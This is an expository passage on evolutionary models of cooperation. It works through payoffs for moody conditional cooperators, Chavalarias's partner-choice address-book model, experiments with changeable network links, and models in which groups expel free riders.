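Tit-for-tat responds fully to a partner's last move. The conditional cooperators in the lattice experiment responded much less, and their own last move mattered too. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, asked whether selection could maintain a mix like the one in that experiment. They reduced it to three noisy types:

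- Mostly cooperators cooperate with probability p in every round, whatever their partners do.
- Mostly defectors cooperate with probability 1 − p.
- Moody conditional cooperators cooperate with probability q after defecting. After cooperating, they cooperate again with probability p₀ if none of their partners cooperated and p₁ if all did, with the probability rising in a straight line between the two.

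Each round between two players has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the focal player's move first. The types' probabilities of cooperating after each outcome determine how likely each outcome is to come next. This makes the game a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. In a very long game, the share of rounds spent in each state settles to a fixed value, regardless of how the game began. Multiplying these shares by R, S, T and P and adding the results gives the average payoff for each pairing of types, and the replicator equation then shows how the population changes.

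Their main example has p = 0.83, q = 0.20, p₀ = 0.40 and p₁ = 0.80, with the experiment's payoffs of T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0 cents. Take a moody player paired with a mostly cooperator. After cooperating, the moody player cooperates again with probability 0.17 × 0.40 + 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.732. If r is its long-run rate of cooperation, then

r = 0.732r + 0.20(1 − r)

so r is 0.427. Whenever the moody player cooperates, the mostly cooperator earns 7 with probability 0.83 and 10 with probability 0.17, or 7.51 on average. When the moody player defects, the partner earns nothing either way. The mostly cooperator thus averages 0.427 × 7.51 = 3.21 cents per round.

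A moody player cooperates with a mostly defector in only 27.3% of rounds. The defector earns 9.49 cents each time, for an average of 2.59. The remaining pairings work in the same way and give these payoffs in cents:

| | Against a mostly cooperator | Against a mostly defector | Against a moody player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly cooperator** | 6.23 | 1.28 | 3.21 |
| **Mostly defector** | 7.88 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
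| **Moody player** | 7.24 | 1.56 | 2.77 |

The coexistence point has 10.9% mostly cooperators, 38.8% mostly defectors and 50.3% moody players. The payoffs there are indeed equal:

- mostly cooperators: 0.109 × 6.23 + 0.388 × 1.28 + 0.503 × 3.21 ≈ 2.79
- mostly defectors: 0.109 × 7.88 + 0.388 × 1.61 + 0.503 × 2.59 ≈ 2.79
- moody players: 0.109 × 7.24 + 0.388 × 1.56 + 0.503 × 2.77 ≈ 2.79

Unlike the tit-for-tat model without mutation, this model has a stable mix of all three types, to which the population returns after a small disturbance. A population of mostly defectors is also stable, so the starting mix determines the outcome.

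The mix also resembles the last part of the lattice experiment, where about 5% of volunteers were pure or mostly cooperators, 41% were pure or mostly defectors and 54% were conditional cooperators. But Grujić and colleagues chose the four probabilities to roughly represent the first and last parts of the experiment, and the point's location is very sensitive to them. For example, lowering p₁ from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the share of mostly cooperators from 10.9% to about 4%.

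There is no coexistence point when the probabilities are fitted to either part of the experiment. The payoff formulas show that the reason differs between the two fits.

| | First part | Last part |
|---|---|---|
| q, p₀, p₁ (p = 0.83 in both) | 0.26, 0.44, 0.60 | 0.21, 0.34, 0.98 |
| Moody player's cooperation with mostly cooperators | 38% | 62% |
| Moody player's cooperation with mostly defectors | 33% | 28% |
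| Mostly cooperator's payoff against a moody player | 2.84 | 4.65 |
| Mostly defector's payoff against a moody player | 3.11 | 2.62 |
| Moody player's payoff against another moody player | 3.04 | 4.96 |

In the first part, moody players hardly distinguished between the other two types. To earn as much as a mostly defector, a mostly cooperator needs 26% more cooperation from its partners, but it would have received only 15% more, so mostly defectors take over. In the last part, moody players distinguished strongly between them and cooperated well with one another. Mostly cooperators, who defect by chance in 17% of rounds, earn less than moody players against every type and die out, and moody players take over from almost any starting mix.

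The coexistence point also depends on the weak dilemma. Suppose the players in the main example kept the same probabilities but played a donation game. Among moody players, a mostly cooperator receives cooperation in 42.7% of rounds and a moody player in 31.8%. In return, the mostly cooperator pays the cost in 83% of rounds instead of 31.8%. This is worthwhile only if

0.109b > 0.512c

so the benefit must be at least 4.7 times the cost, which puts both dilemma ratios below 0.27. In any stronger donation game, moody players out-earn mostly cooperators at every mix. Tit-for-tat could protect altruists in far stronger dilemmas because it makes a partner's defection much more expensive.

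### Larger groups

Players on the lattice had eight neighbours, so Grujić and colleagues extended the model to groups in which each player chooses one move per round and plays it against everyone else. The results worsen quickly as groups grow.

| Group size | Coexistence of all three types |
|---|---|
| 2 | A stable point over a fairly wide range of probabilities |
| 3 | A stable point, but over a narrower range |
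| 4 | A stable point only when p is close to 1, and in an extremely narrow range |
| 5 | None found |
| Infinite | Impossible |

In the example for groups of four, a change of about 1% in p₁ noticeably shifts the point, and more starting mixes lead to defection than to coexistence. The results are qualitatively the same for plain conditional cooperators, who ignore their own last move.

For an infinitely large group, let κ be the share of all moves that are cooperative. The difference in payoff between mostly defectors and mostly cooperators is then

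W_D − W_C = (2p − 1)[κ(T − R) + (1 − κ)(P − S)]

In a prisoner's dilemma, this is positive at every mix if p is above one half. The expression in square brackets is the payoff gap from the one-shot game, with κ in place of the share of cooperators. The same gap appears here because one player's move no longer affects how anyone else behaves, so others again treat cooperators and defectors alike.

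The same thing happens gradually in finite groups. In a pair with p₀ = 0.40 and p₁ = 0.80, one cooperative move raises the chance that a moody partner who has just cooperated will do so again by 0.40. In a group of nine, it raises that chance by only 0.05 for each of the eight others. Their total response is no larger than the single partner's, but the cooperator gives up the gain from defecting in eight games instead of one.

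Grujić and colleagues suggest several reasons why the types might nevertheless coexist in groups of nine:

- The replicator equation may be the wrong description of how human behaviour evolved over long periods.
- Games may be too short for the long-run averages to apply.
- People may treat a group as if it were a single average opponent, and carry over behaviour that suits pairs.
- The moody type may hide many different rules, and this variety might sustain coexistence.

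Coexistence is easiest in pairs, which makes the third suggestion attractive, but it explains the behaviour in the experiment and not the similar earnings. Selection would have equalised earnings in pairs, not in groups of nine, so the similar earnings on the lattice would be partly a coincidence. Variety among moody players could in principle explain both the behaviour and the earnings, but Grujić and colleagues left that calculation for later work.

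In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, unconditional cooperators coexisted with hump-shaped players in groups of eight to 13. The paper also shows that this pairing can be stable in groups of any size from three if the public good instead appears abruptly at a threshold and the return is 0.4 per member. With ordinary defectors as the exploiters, coexistence would need groups of at least 11, and hump-shaped players could then invade.

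The inequality for infinite groups does not apply to this game, where one extra contributor can be decisive. But when the threshold was somewhat less abrupt, unconditional cooperators fell to about 2% in groups of 16, and defectors became the most common type.

### Adding unconditional cooperators to a mixed population

Altruists give defectors someone to exploit, but they can also stop cooperation from breaking down among conditional cooperators. The tit-for-tat model without mistakes includes only the harmful effect. In that model, whether defectors take over depends only on the share of tit-for-tat players, so replacing a fifth of them with altruists raises the combined starting share of the two types needed to prevent a takeover. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the required share rises from 5.6% to 6.9%. With both dilemma ratios at 4.5, it rises from 50% to 62.5%.

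If the population is safely above that threshold, the altruists survive. The first example starts with 50% defectors, 40% tit-for-tat players and 10% altruists, and ends with no defectors, 90% tit-for-tat players and 10% altruists. The altruists' share of the whole population barely changes, but their share of the non-defectors falls from a fifth to a tenth.

The helpful effect of unconditional cooperators is clearest when people respond to reputation, which is called indirect reciprocity. In its simplest version, partners change every round, and conditional cooperators help anyone who helped somebody else in the previous round. A conditional cooperator who refuses to help a defector then looks like a defector to the next partner, who also refuses. One defector can set off a chain of refusals among people who are all willing to cooperate. An unconditional cooperator breaks the chain by helping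 whatever the partner did in the previous round.

In simulations of reputation games on networks, replacing a fifth of the conditional cooperators with altruists usually leaves fewer defectors at the end if the benefit of cooperation is high. When the benefit is low and cooperators start in the minority, the altruists make no difference or help the defectors. They also stop reducing defection if players often misjudge reputations or fail to carry out their intended moves.

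In Brandt and Sigmund's model of indirect reciprocity, defectors take over if m, the probability that a player knows what the partner did last time, is below c/(wb), adjusted slightly for mistakes. With the usual parameter values and a 1% error rate, this threshold is 37%. Above it, all three types earn the same when conditional cooperators make up a particular share of the population, which is 37% if everyone is fully informed. The population can rest at any mix with that share. Small disturbances die out near some of these mixes, but near others a small fall in the share of conditional cooperators lets defectors take over.

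Conditional cooperators can sometimes restart cooperation without any altruists. In *Evolution of Cooperation with Heterogeneous Conditional Cooperators*, Battu, Pammi and Srinivasan (2018) simulated 100 agents. Each donated if enough others had donated in the previous generation, and the number required varied between agents. Donations fell to zero when agents followed their rules strictly, but donation rates could exceed 90% when agents occasionally donated against their rules. The benefit was ten times the cost, so both dilemma ratios were only 0.11. Someone watching a few rounds could easily mistake these occasional donations for unconditional cooperation.

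Bruni and Smerilli (2010), in *Cooperation and diversity. An evolutionary approach*, conclude that a variety of strategies favours cooperation, including less conditional forms. But variety helps unconditional cooperators only if others reward them for cooperating. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) models a public goods game in which contributions benefit only the other members. Its conditional cooperators coexist stably with defectors, but their reputation rule always classifies unconditional cooperators as bad. Unconditional cooperators are therefore treated no better than defectors, and they go extinct from every starting mix that includes all three types.

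## Partner choice

Partner choice protects altruists by changing who their partners are or how many they have, whereas reciprocity protects them by changing how their partners behave. With partner choice, cooperators and defectors no longer meet the same people equally often. Altruists can gain through clustering, where more of their partners are cooperators, or through popularity, where they play more games than defectors do.

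Popularity alone has to be considerable to make up for exploitation. If a share q of all partners cooperate, an altruist earns as much as a defector only by playing

[qT + (1 − q)P] / [qR + (1 − q)S]

times as many games. Several experiments on partner choice use T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = −1. With these payoffs, an altruist needs 1.75 times as many games if all partners cooperate and 2.7 times as many if half of them do. If fewer than a fifth cooperate, the altruist loses on the average game, and extra partners only add to the loss.

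### The address-book model

In Chavalarias's model, agents cannot refuse to play, and altruists survive because they are popular. In each period, every agent opens a game with one partner by cooperating or defecting. It also replies separately to every agent that opened a game with it, so a popular agent may play many games in a period. Each agent keeps an address book of living partners who cooperated when it moved first.

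An agent approaches a random member of the population with probability e, the exploration rate, or whenever its address book is empty. Otherwise, it approaches someone in its address book. At e = 1, all matching is random and cooperation cannot last.

At the end of the period, each agent adds up its payoffs from all its games. It then survives with probability θ, so at θ = 0.99 agents live for 100 periods on average. A newcomer with an empty address book replaces each agent that dies. The newcomer copies the type of an existing agent, and is more likely to copy one with a higher total payoff. The payoffs are T = 1, R = r, P = p and S = 0, usually with r = 1 − p.

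| | Opening to someone in the address book | Opening to a stranger | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Picks a name at random and plays C | C | C |
| **Reciprocator** | Picks a name at random and plays C | C if reciprocators' share is above p/r, otherwise D | Copies the opening move |
| **Selfish agent** | Plays D to a known altruist, or C if it knows only reciprocators | C if reciprocators' share is above p/r, otherwise D | D |

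These reciprocators are less friendly than tit-for-tat players because they treat strangers the same way selfish agents do. While reciprocators are scarce, both types defect when they first meet strangers. Only altruists respond to defection by cooperating, so only altruists enter their address books. Selfish agents then return to exploit the altruists again, while reciprocators return to cooperate with them.

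An altruist who cooperates with a defecting stranger therefore gives up some payoff now for a possible larger gain later. Suppose that p = 0.25, e = 0.7 and θ = 0.99, and that the stranger is a reciprocator who knows no other altruist. The altruist gives up 0.25 by playing C instead of D. Both players then remain alive for about 50 periods on average, and the reciprocator returns in 30% of them. The altruist gains 0.75 from each of these 15 visits, or about 11 in total.

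### A worked example

Let x be the share of altruists and z the share of reciprocators. While reciprocators are below p/r, the probability that a reciprocator or selfish agent knows at least one altruist is

K = θx/(1 − θ + θx)

The population has z/x reciprocators for every altruist, so returning reciprocators bring each altruist an income of

(1 − e) × K × (z/x) × r

per period. Altruists are most sought after when they are rare, because many reciprocators then share a few of them.

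Take e = 0.7, p = 0.25, r = 0.75 and θ = 0.99, with 1% altruists, 19% reciprocators and 80% selfish agents. K is then about 0.50, and each altruist receives 0.3 × 0.50 × 19 ≈ 2.8 visits per period from returning reciprocators, worth 2.13. The full payoff formulas of Chavalarias give these averages per period:

| | Altruist | Reciprocator | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits received | 15.6 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
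| Earnings from own opening move | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Earnings from replies | 2.14 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| **Total** | **2.46** | **0.56** | **0.59** |

Altruists earn slightly less than the other agents when they open, and about ten times as much when they reply. Roughly 12 of their 15.6 visits come from selfish agents returning to exploit them, and altruists earn nothing from these visits. Reciprocators earn a little less than selfish agents because they don't exploit the altruists they know.

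If selfish agents replace the reciprocators, the altruists still receive many visits but benefit from hardly any of them. Their payoff falls to 0.24, compared with 0.59 for selfish agents.

The formulas leave out the chance that an agent's only acquaintance dies before the agent finds another, which matters when altruists are this rare. Allowing for such deaths lowers K from 0.50 to about 0.36. Altruists then earn about 1.9, still more than three times as much as selfish agents.

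### Starting from a selfish population

Chavalarias proves three theorems for an infinitely large population:

- **Theorem 1** gives the average payoff of each type while reciprocators are too rare for opening with C to pay. It treats the shares of the types as constant during an agent's life.
- **Theorem 2** concerns a population of altruists and selfish agents only. An all-selfish population is evolutionarily stable, which means that a few altruists who enter it earn less than the selfish agents and disappear.
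- **Theorem 3** concerns a population of reciprocators and selfish agents only. While reciprocators are below the threshold, both types behave identically and earn the same, so their shares drift.

Theorem 2 holds because a lone altruist among selfish agents earns nothing, while selfish agents earn 2p per period from one another (p from an opening move and p from a reply). Larger groups of altruists can sometimes survive without reciprocators. At e = p = 0.3, the formulas give a minimum share of about 6% for this. At e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, altruists without reciprocators earn less than selfish agents whatever their share.

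Cooperation can therefore start from an all-selfish population in two steps. Reciprocators first spread by random drift among the selfish agents, and altruists then invade. In *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks*, Chavalarias calls the drift the bottleneck, but only a small rise in reciprocators may be needed. By the formulas, at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, altruists can invade once reciprocators exceed 1.6% of the population, or about 3% after allowing for the deaths of acquaintances. In a population of 1,000, a single reciprocator's descendants have about a 1 in 30 chance of reaching 3% before dying out.

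A few altruist mutants can still fail to spread through bad luck, since each has to live long enough to become known. But partner choice explains how altruists become common as well as how they survive afterwards. Many models of cooperation on networks do not cover the initial spread, and Chavalarias points out that several of them start with at least half the population cooperating.

### Where the population settles

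The first simulation used e = p = 0.3, which makes both dilemma ratios 0.75. Each of the ten runs started with 500 agents, of which 10% were altruists, 10% reciprocators and 80% selfish. The selfish agents disappeared, leaving a mix of altruists and reciprocators that Chavalarias describes as fully cooperative.

By the payoff formulas, the two remaining types can stably coexist at about 86% altruists and 14% reciprocators. About 4% of all opening moves would then be defections, because reciprocators this rare do better by opening with D against strangers. If reciprocators made up more than 43% of the population, they would open with C, everyone would always cooperate, and the two shares would drift.

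The second simulation used e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, with both dilemma ratios at 0.5. It ran with 1,000 agents for 25,000 periods, or 250 average lifetimes, starting from the mix in the worked example. All three types survived, and their shares circled the point calculated from the formulas, which is 26% altruists, 23% reciprocators and 51% selfish agents.

Chavalarias finds such points by searching for mixes at which no share changes, but these mixes are not necessarily stable. This one is stable according to the formulas. After a small disturbance, the population returns to it without repeatedly overshooting, although some disturbances take about 50 generations to shrink by half. The circling in the simulation therefore probably comes from chance, or from the time address books take to adjust, rather than from a cycle like those with tit-for-tat.

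A short calculation explains why selfish agents vanish in one simulation and persist in the other. In a population where everyone cooperates, each agent earns r from its opening move and r from an average of one reply, a total of 2r. A rare selfish agent that knows an altruist earns 1 by exploiting it with probability 1 − e, and r from a stranger otherwise. It also earns 1 by defecting on each stranger who opens to it, but nobody comes back, so it receives only e such visits per period. Its total is 1 + er, which is less than 2r when

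dilemma ratio < (1 − e)/e

The limit is 2.3 at e = 0.3 and 0.43 at e = 0.7. The first simulation's ratio of 0.75 is well below its limit, but the second simulation's ratio of 0.5 is slightly above its limit, which is too high to keep selfish agents out.

With θ = 0.99, coexistence points with all three types occur in a band around the line p = 0.5 − 0.35e. On this line, the dilemma ratio is about 0.5 at e = 0.7, 0.9 at e = 0.5 and 1.9 at e = 0.3. Partner choice can therefore sustain altruists in fairly strong dilemmas, but only if agents seldom have to deal with strangers. Agents must also live long enough to get to know one another. Cooperation disappears when they live for two periods on average (θ = 0.5), but points with all three types exist when they live for ten (θ = 0.9).

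Chavalarias notes that most of these points have more reciprocators than altruists, as in experiments. The agreement is loose, because the second simulation's point has slightly more altruists than reciprocators, and 26% altruists is several times the share found with complete contribution plans.

### What popularity depends on

In the worked example, an altruist plays nearly 17 games per period and a selfish agent fewer than two. Chavalarias allows each agent only one opening move per period because people's time is limited, but lets agents reply to any number of visitors. Since S = 0, the 12 visits from selfish agents don't reduce the altruist's payoff.

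Subtracting 0.13 from all four payoffs, to account for the time or effort of each game, would leave both dilemma ratios at 0.5 but eliminate the altruists' advantage over selfish agents. Subtracting 0.25 would turn the game into a scaled-down version of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Altruists would then lose 1.7 per period, while selfish agents would still earn 0.12. With partner choice, the absolute payoffs matter because some types play far more often than others.

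Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, found a similar effect on networks with fixed links. Once each game cost about a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation, players with many links earned less than players with few, and having well-connected players no longer helped cooperation.

The model also assumes that agents know the share of each type in the population, but they use this only to choose their first move with a stranger. In the worked example, they would make the same choice for any estimate of the reciprocators' share below a third, so moderate errors in the estimate would not change the outcome.

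Chavalarias expects cooperation to survive occasional errors in carrying out moves, and a rough calculation supports him. If reciprocators drop an altruist who accidentally answers C with D, the average number of visits from a reciprocator who knows one altruist falls from 15 to 13 at an error rate of 1%, and to six at 10%.

Altruists are much more vulnerable to new types. An agent could always reply with C, as an altruist does, but open like a selfish agent. Others judge agents only by their replies, so it would get into the same address books as an altruist and receive the same visits. At the three-type coexistence point, it would earn about 14% more than an altruist by exploiting strangers and known altruists. Selection would therefore begin to replace altruists with agents that cooperate unconditionally only when they reply.

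A more deceptive agent could reply with C until others had entered it in their address books and then answer their C with D. If a reciprocator drops the agent after one defection, the agent gains 0.25 and may lose a series of visits worth 0.75 each. If the reciprocator keeps the agent in its address book, the agent would earn 1 from every such visit, while an altruist would earn only 0.75. The steps Chavalarias lists for his simulation remove names only when agents die, although his discussion of errors assumes that agents also drop partners who defect.

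Real people may also have to pay to learn how a stranger behaves. In an experiment on networks with changeable links, *Know Thy Neighbor* found that charging for this information can hurt cooperation.

### Clustering and refusal

In most other models of partner choice, players can leave or refuse partners who defect, so cooperators end up mainly with one another. Chavalarias objects in *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks* that such models do not explain altruists, because a player who cooperates with the partners it accepts and refuses the rest is in effect a conditional cooperator.

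Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, show what clustering can achieve when links change much faster than strategies. Links form and break at rates that depend on the two players' types, so each kind of pair has a link for a certain share of the time:

share of time linked = formation rate/(formation rate + breaking rate)

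In the main example, every link forms at a rate of 0.16. Links between two cooperators break at a rate of 0.1, those between a cooperator and a defector at 0.8, and those between two defectors at 0.32. These pairs are therefore linked 62%, 17% and 33% of the time, respectively. Two players earn nothing from each other while they are unlinked, so multiplying each payoff by the share of time that pair is linked gives the game they effectively play.

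| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original donation game, b = 1, c = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After multiplying by the share of time linked | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.08 |

The reward for mutual cooperation (R) is now higher than the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T), so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. The temptation ratio has fallen from 1 to −0.46 and the risk ratio from 1 to 0.27. Cooperators usually take over if they start as more than about 37% of the population. With the same linking rates, this threshold rises in proportion to the original dilemma ratio. Once that ratio reaches about 2.7, cooperators cannot take over, whatever the starting mix.

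Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated partner choice among 1,000 players with an average of 30 links each. A player linked to a defector wants to move the link to one of that defector's neighbours. If the two disagree, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to prevail. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, both dilemma ratios are again 1. Cooperators eliminated defectors when links changed more than about four times as fast as strategies, and lost when links changed much more slowly.

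The critical speed rises with the number of links, because players have more bad links to replace. The speed at which players react can also evolve. *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) describes an arms race between cooperators and defectors to adjust their links more quickly.

Popularity also matters in the model of Santos and colleagues. Near the critical speed, the few surviving cooperators attract many links and become the best-connected players. This benefits them even though each link to a defector lowers their payoff by 1, because they can try to drop such links. Chavalarias's altruists cannot do this, which is why a small loss per game harms them so much.

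Refusal also makes it harder for the types to coexist. In both prisoner's dilemma models, the population usually ends up with only cooperators or only defectors. Chavalarias's selfish agents can survive alongside altruists because altruists cannot leave them.

The two explanations predict different networks. If popularity sustains altruists, many reciprocators and selfish agents should list the same few altruists, who need not list one another. In network terms, these altruists would be authorities, members that many well-placed others point to, and the agents who list many of them would be hubs. If altruists survive by clustering, some of them should be both hubs and authorities. In a network of 100 agents at e = 0.7 and p = 0.25, Chavalarias found that all ten leading authorities were altruists and all ten leading hubs were reciprocators or selfish agents. One sentence in his article swaps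 the two labels, but the figure and the earlier version of the article match the result given here.

Field data support clustering more than popularity that keeps growing. *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society* tracked which men named one another as cooperation partners. Nominations were far more likely when they returned an earlier one (odds ratio 4.6) or closed a triangle among three men (odds ratio 4.2). Men who already had many nominations had 42% lower odds of receiving more, perhaps because a man can help only so many others. But the popular men were not necessarily unconditional cooperators, so the study tests how the network is structured, not whether unconditional cooperators persist in it.

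In *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, too, the quality of partners matters more than their number. Agents with stable personality traits cut links to the partners with the worst records of defection. The average number of links soon settles, and differences in performance come mainly from which partners the agents keep.

### Experiments with changeable links

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation stayed high when human players could update their links frequently. Players tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

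Unlike in the previous experiment, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose which links to revise. They ran 94 online games of 12 rounds, each with 24 players who could see everyone's last five moves. Anyone could cut a link alone, but a new link needed both players' consent. Most of the games used payoffs of 7, 4, 1 and −1, which give a temptation ratio of 1 and a risk ratio of 0.67.

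Cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100% when players could change partners every round or every third round, while it declined in fixed networks. The effect was significant even with changes only every third round. But cooperation fell sharply near the end of the game and finished as low as it did without partner choice. Unconditional cooperators would have cooperated until the last round, so most of these players must have been cooperating for some other reason, such as keeping their partners.

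Cooperators rarely punished defectors by cutting links. Only 10% of all updates were deletions, and when players could update their links every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed. Wang and colleagues explain that a new link to a cooperator brought 4 points, whereas cutting a link to a defector saved only 1 point. When a few defectors appeared in later rounds, cooperators often started defecting instead of cutting links to them, and cooperation collapsed.

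The researchers then changed P from 1 to −1 and S from −1 to −5. The share of deletions rose to 22%, and cooperation came close to 100% in many games and lasted longer. This supports their argument that absolute payoffs matter when people choose partners. But the change also lowered the temptation ratio to 0.6 and raised the risk ratio to 0.8, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of absolute payoffs.

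The experiment gave altruists little chance to earn more by attracting more partners. When players could make three or five updates a round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. A cooperator could then have no more partners than a defector, and would have earned less from the same partners.

Some experiments build the reward for cooperation into the design. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, participants played for points with T = 60, R = 30, P = 0 and S = −30, so both ratios were 1. After about a fifth of the games, they and their partner chose whether to stay together, and the partner was more likely to leave a participant who had recently defected. This design can show how people respond to the threat of losing a partner, but not whether steady cooperators attract partners when other people can react as they like.

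Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, come closest to testing whether being cooperative benefits the cooperator. They classified people as prosocial or egoistic using a questionnaire completed an average of 26 days before the experiment. They then placed 360 of these people in networks of 12, some containing only one type and others half of each. Everyone started with three partners and played 12 rounds with the payoffs 7, 4, 1 and −1, choosing a separate move for each partner.

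In the networks with changeable links, players could drop a partner after each round. A player who dropped someone received a random new partner, but the dropped player received no replacement. Nobody saw a new partner's record, so reputation could not affect the matching. The drop rate was 15% for partners who had cooperated and 41% for partners who had defected.

By the end, prosocial players in the mixed networks had gained an average of 0.48 partners, and egoists had lost an average of 0.36. Changeable links significantly raised earnings for prosocial players but not for egoists, and prosocial players earned more overall.

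Having more partners cannot by itself explain why prosocial players earned more than egoists. Prosocial players finished with about 3.5 partners and egoists with 2.6, a difference of about a third. Under these payoffs, an unconditional cooperator needs at least 75% more games to earn as much as an unconditional defector, although neither group cooperated or defected unconditionally. Melamed and colleagues found that prosocial players earned more because their relationships lasted longer.

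Most of the prosocial players were probably conditional cooperators. Half of the 1,174 people who took the questionnaire qualified as prosocial, far more than the few per cent whom other experiments classify as unconditional cooperators. Prosocial players also often answered defection with defection, especially when they could not leave. Once the researchers accounted for how often people had cooperated with each partner, being prosocial made no further difference to how long relationships lasted. Partners responded to behaviour, so an unconditional cooperator should keep partners at least as well as a conditional one.

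The rates at which players dropped one another suggest that this could compensate an unconditional cooperator in a longer game. If partners always left at these rates, they would stay with the cooperator about 2.7 times as long as with an unconditional defector. Both would receive new partners equally often, since the matching was random, so the cooperator would eventually have about 2.7 times as many partners. That would be enough for the cooperator to earn as much as the defector if partners cooperated about half the time. If partners generally cooperated less often, the cooperator would need to find better partners as well as more of them.

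## Groups that expel free riders

Unlike players in a network, members of a group that shares its output equally cannot cut their link to a single free rider. They can tolerate the free rider, leave the group or expel them. Expelling someone takes effort and benefits everyone who stays, so a member who works but leaves the expelling to others does better than one who does both. In the model of Bowles and Gintis, unconditional cooperators work but do not punish. They survive because punishing cooperators restrain selfish agents, but they undermine cooperation by displacing the punishers. The harm therefore comes from free riding on punishment, whereas in repeated games it came from giving defectors someone to exploit.

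### Work, shirking and expulsion

Bowles and Gintis designed their model with mobile hunter-gatherer bands in mind, which had no government and little stored wealth. A member who works full time produces b and loses c through the effort, and the group divides everything produced equally. Altruists and punishers always work. A selfish agent shirks for a fraction σ of the time and loses c(1 − σ)² through effort, so the last bit of work lowers its payoff the most. Each punisher watches one randomly chosen member per period. If it catches that member shirking, the punisher loses k, and the shirker has to live alone, at a loss, until a group lets it in.

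Let x, y and z be the shares of altruists, selfish agents and punishers in a group. Their payoffs per period are:

- selfish agent: b(1 − yσ) − c(1 − σ)² − zσ
- altruist: b(1 − yσ) − c
- punisher: b(1 − yσ) − c − kyσ

Each payoff is a growth rate, equal to offspring minus the probability of dying. The term yσ is the share of the group's work that nobody does, and zσ approximates a selfish agent's chance of expulsion. This approximation is slightly too high when punishers are common. In a group of 20 with 40% punishers, a full-time shirker's true chance of expulsion is 35%.

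A selfish agent's best choice of σ depends on s, its own estimate of what expulsion would cost it, and on b/n, its share of the output it fails to produce in a group of n:

σ = 1 − (sz + b/n)/(2c)

or zero if this is negative. (The article prints the b/n term with the opposite sign, which would make selfish agents shirk more than 100% of the time in a group without punishers.) Agents inherit s from their parents, so selection gradually corrects estimates that are too high or too low.

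The baseline values are b = 0.2, c = 0.1, k = 0.1 and n = 20. A member who stops working saves 0.1 and loses 0.01 in output, and full cooperation is worth 0.1 to each member, so both dilemma ratios are 0.9. The table applies the formulas to three groups of 20, each with six selfish agents who expect to lose 0.3 if expelled.

| Punishers, altruists, selfish agents | Time selfish agents shirk | Selfish agent's payoff | Altruist's payoff | Punisher's payoff |
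|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 6 | 20% | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| 4, 10, 6 | 65% | 0.019 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| 1, 13, 6 | 88% | 0.102 | 0.048 | 0.021 |

Altruists earn more than punishers in all three groups, and the difference grows with the amount of shirking. Selfish agents do worst in the first two groups and best in the third. They shirk even where it lowers their payoff, because the payoff counts each expulsion as the loss of a whole group member, but the expelled agent loses only s and can return.

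Altruists out-earn selfish agents when

z > (2c + b/n)/(2 − s)

which is 12% here, or three punishers in a group of 20. The benefit b hardly matters to this threshold. With b = 0.12, both dilemma ratios would rise to 4.7 and the threshold would still be 12%. Reciprocity and partner choice both needed more help from other players as the dilemma became stronger, but expulsion works by taking something away from the shirker, and the size of that loss has little to do with b − c. It isn't entirely independent, since exile hurts less when life in a group is worth less. Bowles and Gintis report that the size of net output made little difference in their simulations.

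### One group on its own

Once punishers exceed (2c − b/n)/s of the group, or 63% with these values, selfish agents work full time. Everyone then earns b − c, and the shares of the three types drift. Below that level, selfish agents shirk some of the time, and cooperation can collapse. Altruists displace punishers because expelling shirkers lowers punishers' payoffs. With fewer punishers, selfish agents shirk more, and when punishers fall below about 12%, selfish agents displace the altruists too.

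Only the all-selfish state is asymptotically stable, meaning that the group returns to it after any small change. Bowles and Gintis also write that every mix of the three types below the no-shirking line ends up all-selfish, but their payoff equations do not support this. In the first group in the table, punishers outgrow selfish agents by 0.058 per period, while altruists outgrow punishers by only 0.006. Under the replicator equation, this group would reach the no-shirking line long before altruists displaced the punishers.

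An older model makes this clearer. Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, study villagers who share a fishery, forest or pasture. Defectors harvest too much, cooperators hold back, and enforcers hold back and also sanction every defector. Each sanction costs the defector δ. Sethi and Somanathan prove that a mix of cooperators and enforcers, with no defectors, is stable if the enforcers' share is above

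(gain from overharvesting)/(δn)

where n is the number of villagers. If overharvesting brings in 10 and each of 50 villagers can inflict a loss of 1, enforcers have to make up more than 20%. The cost of sanctioning does not appear in the formula, because at such a mix there is nobody to sanction. When a few defectors turn up, they disappear quickly, and the enforcers lose only a little ground to the cooperators in the meantime. Bowles and Gintis describe this as a model whose equilibrium contains no punishers, but it is only stable with enough of them.

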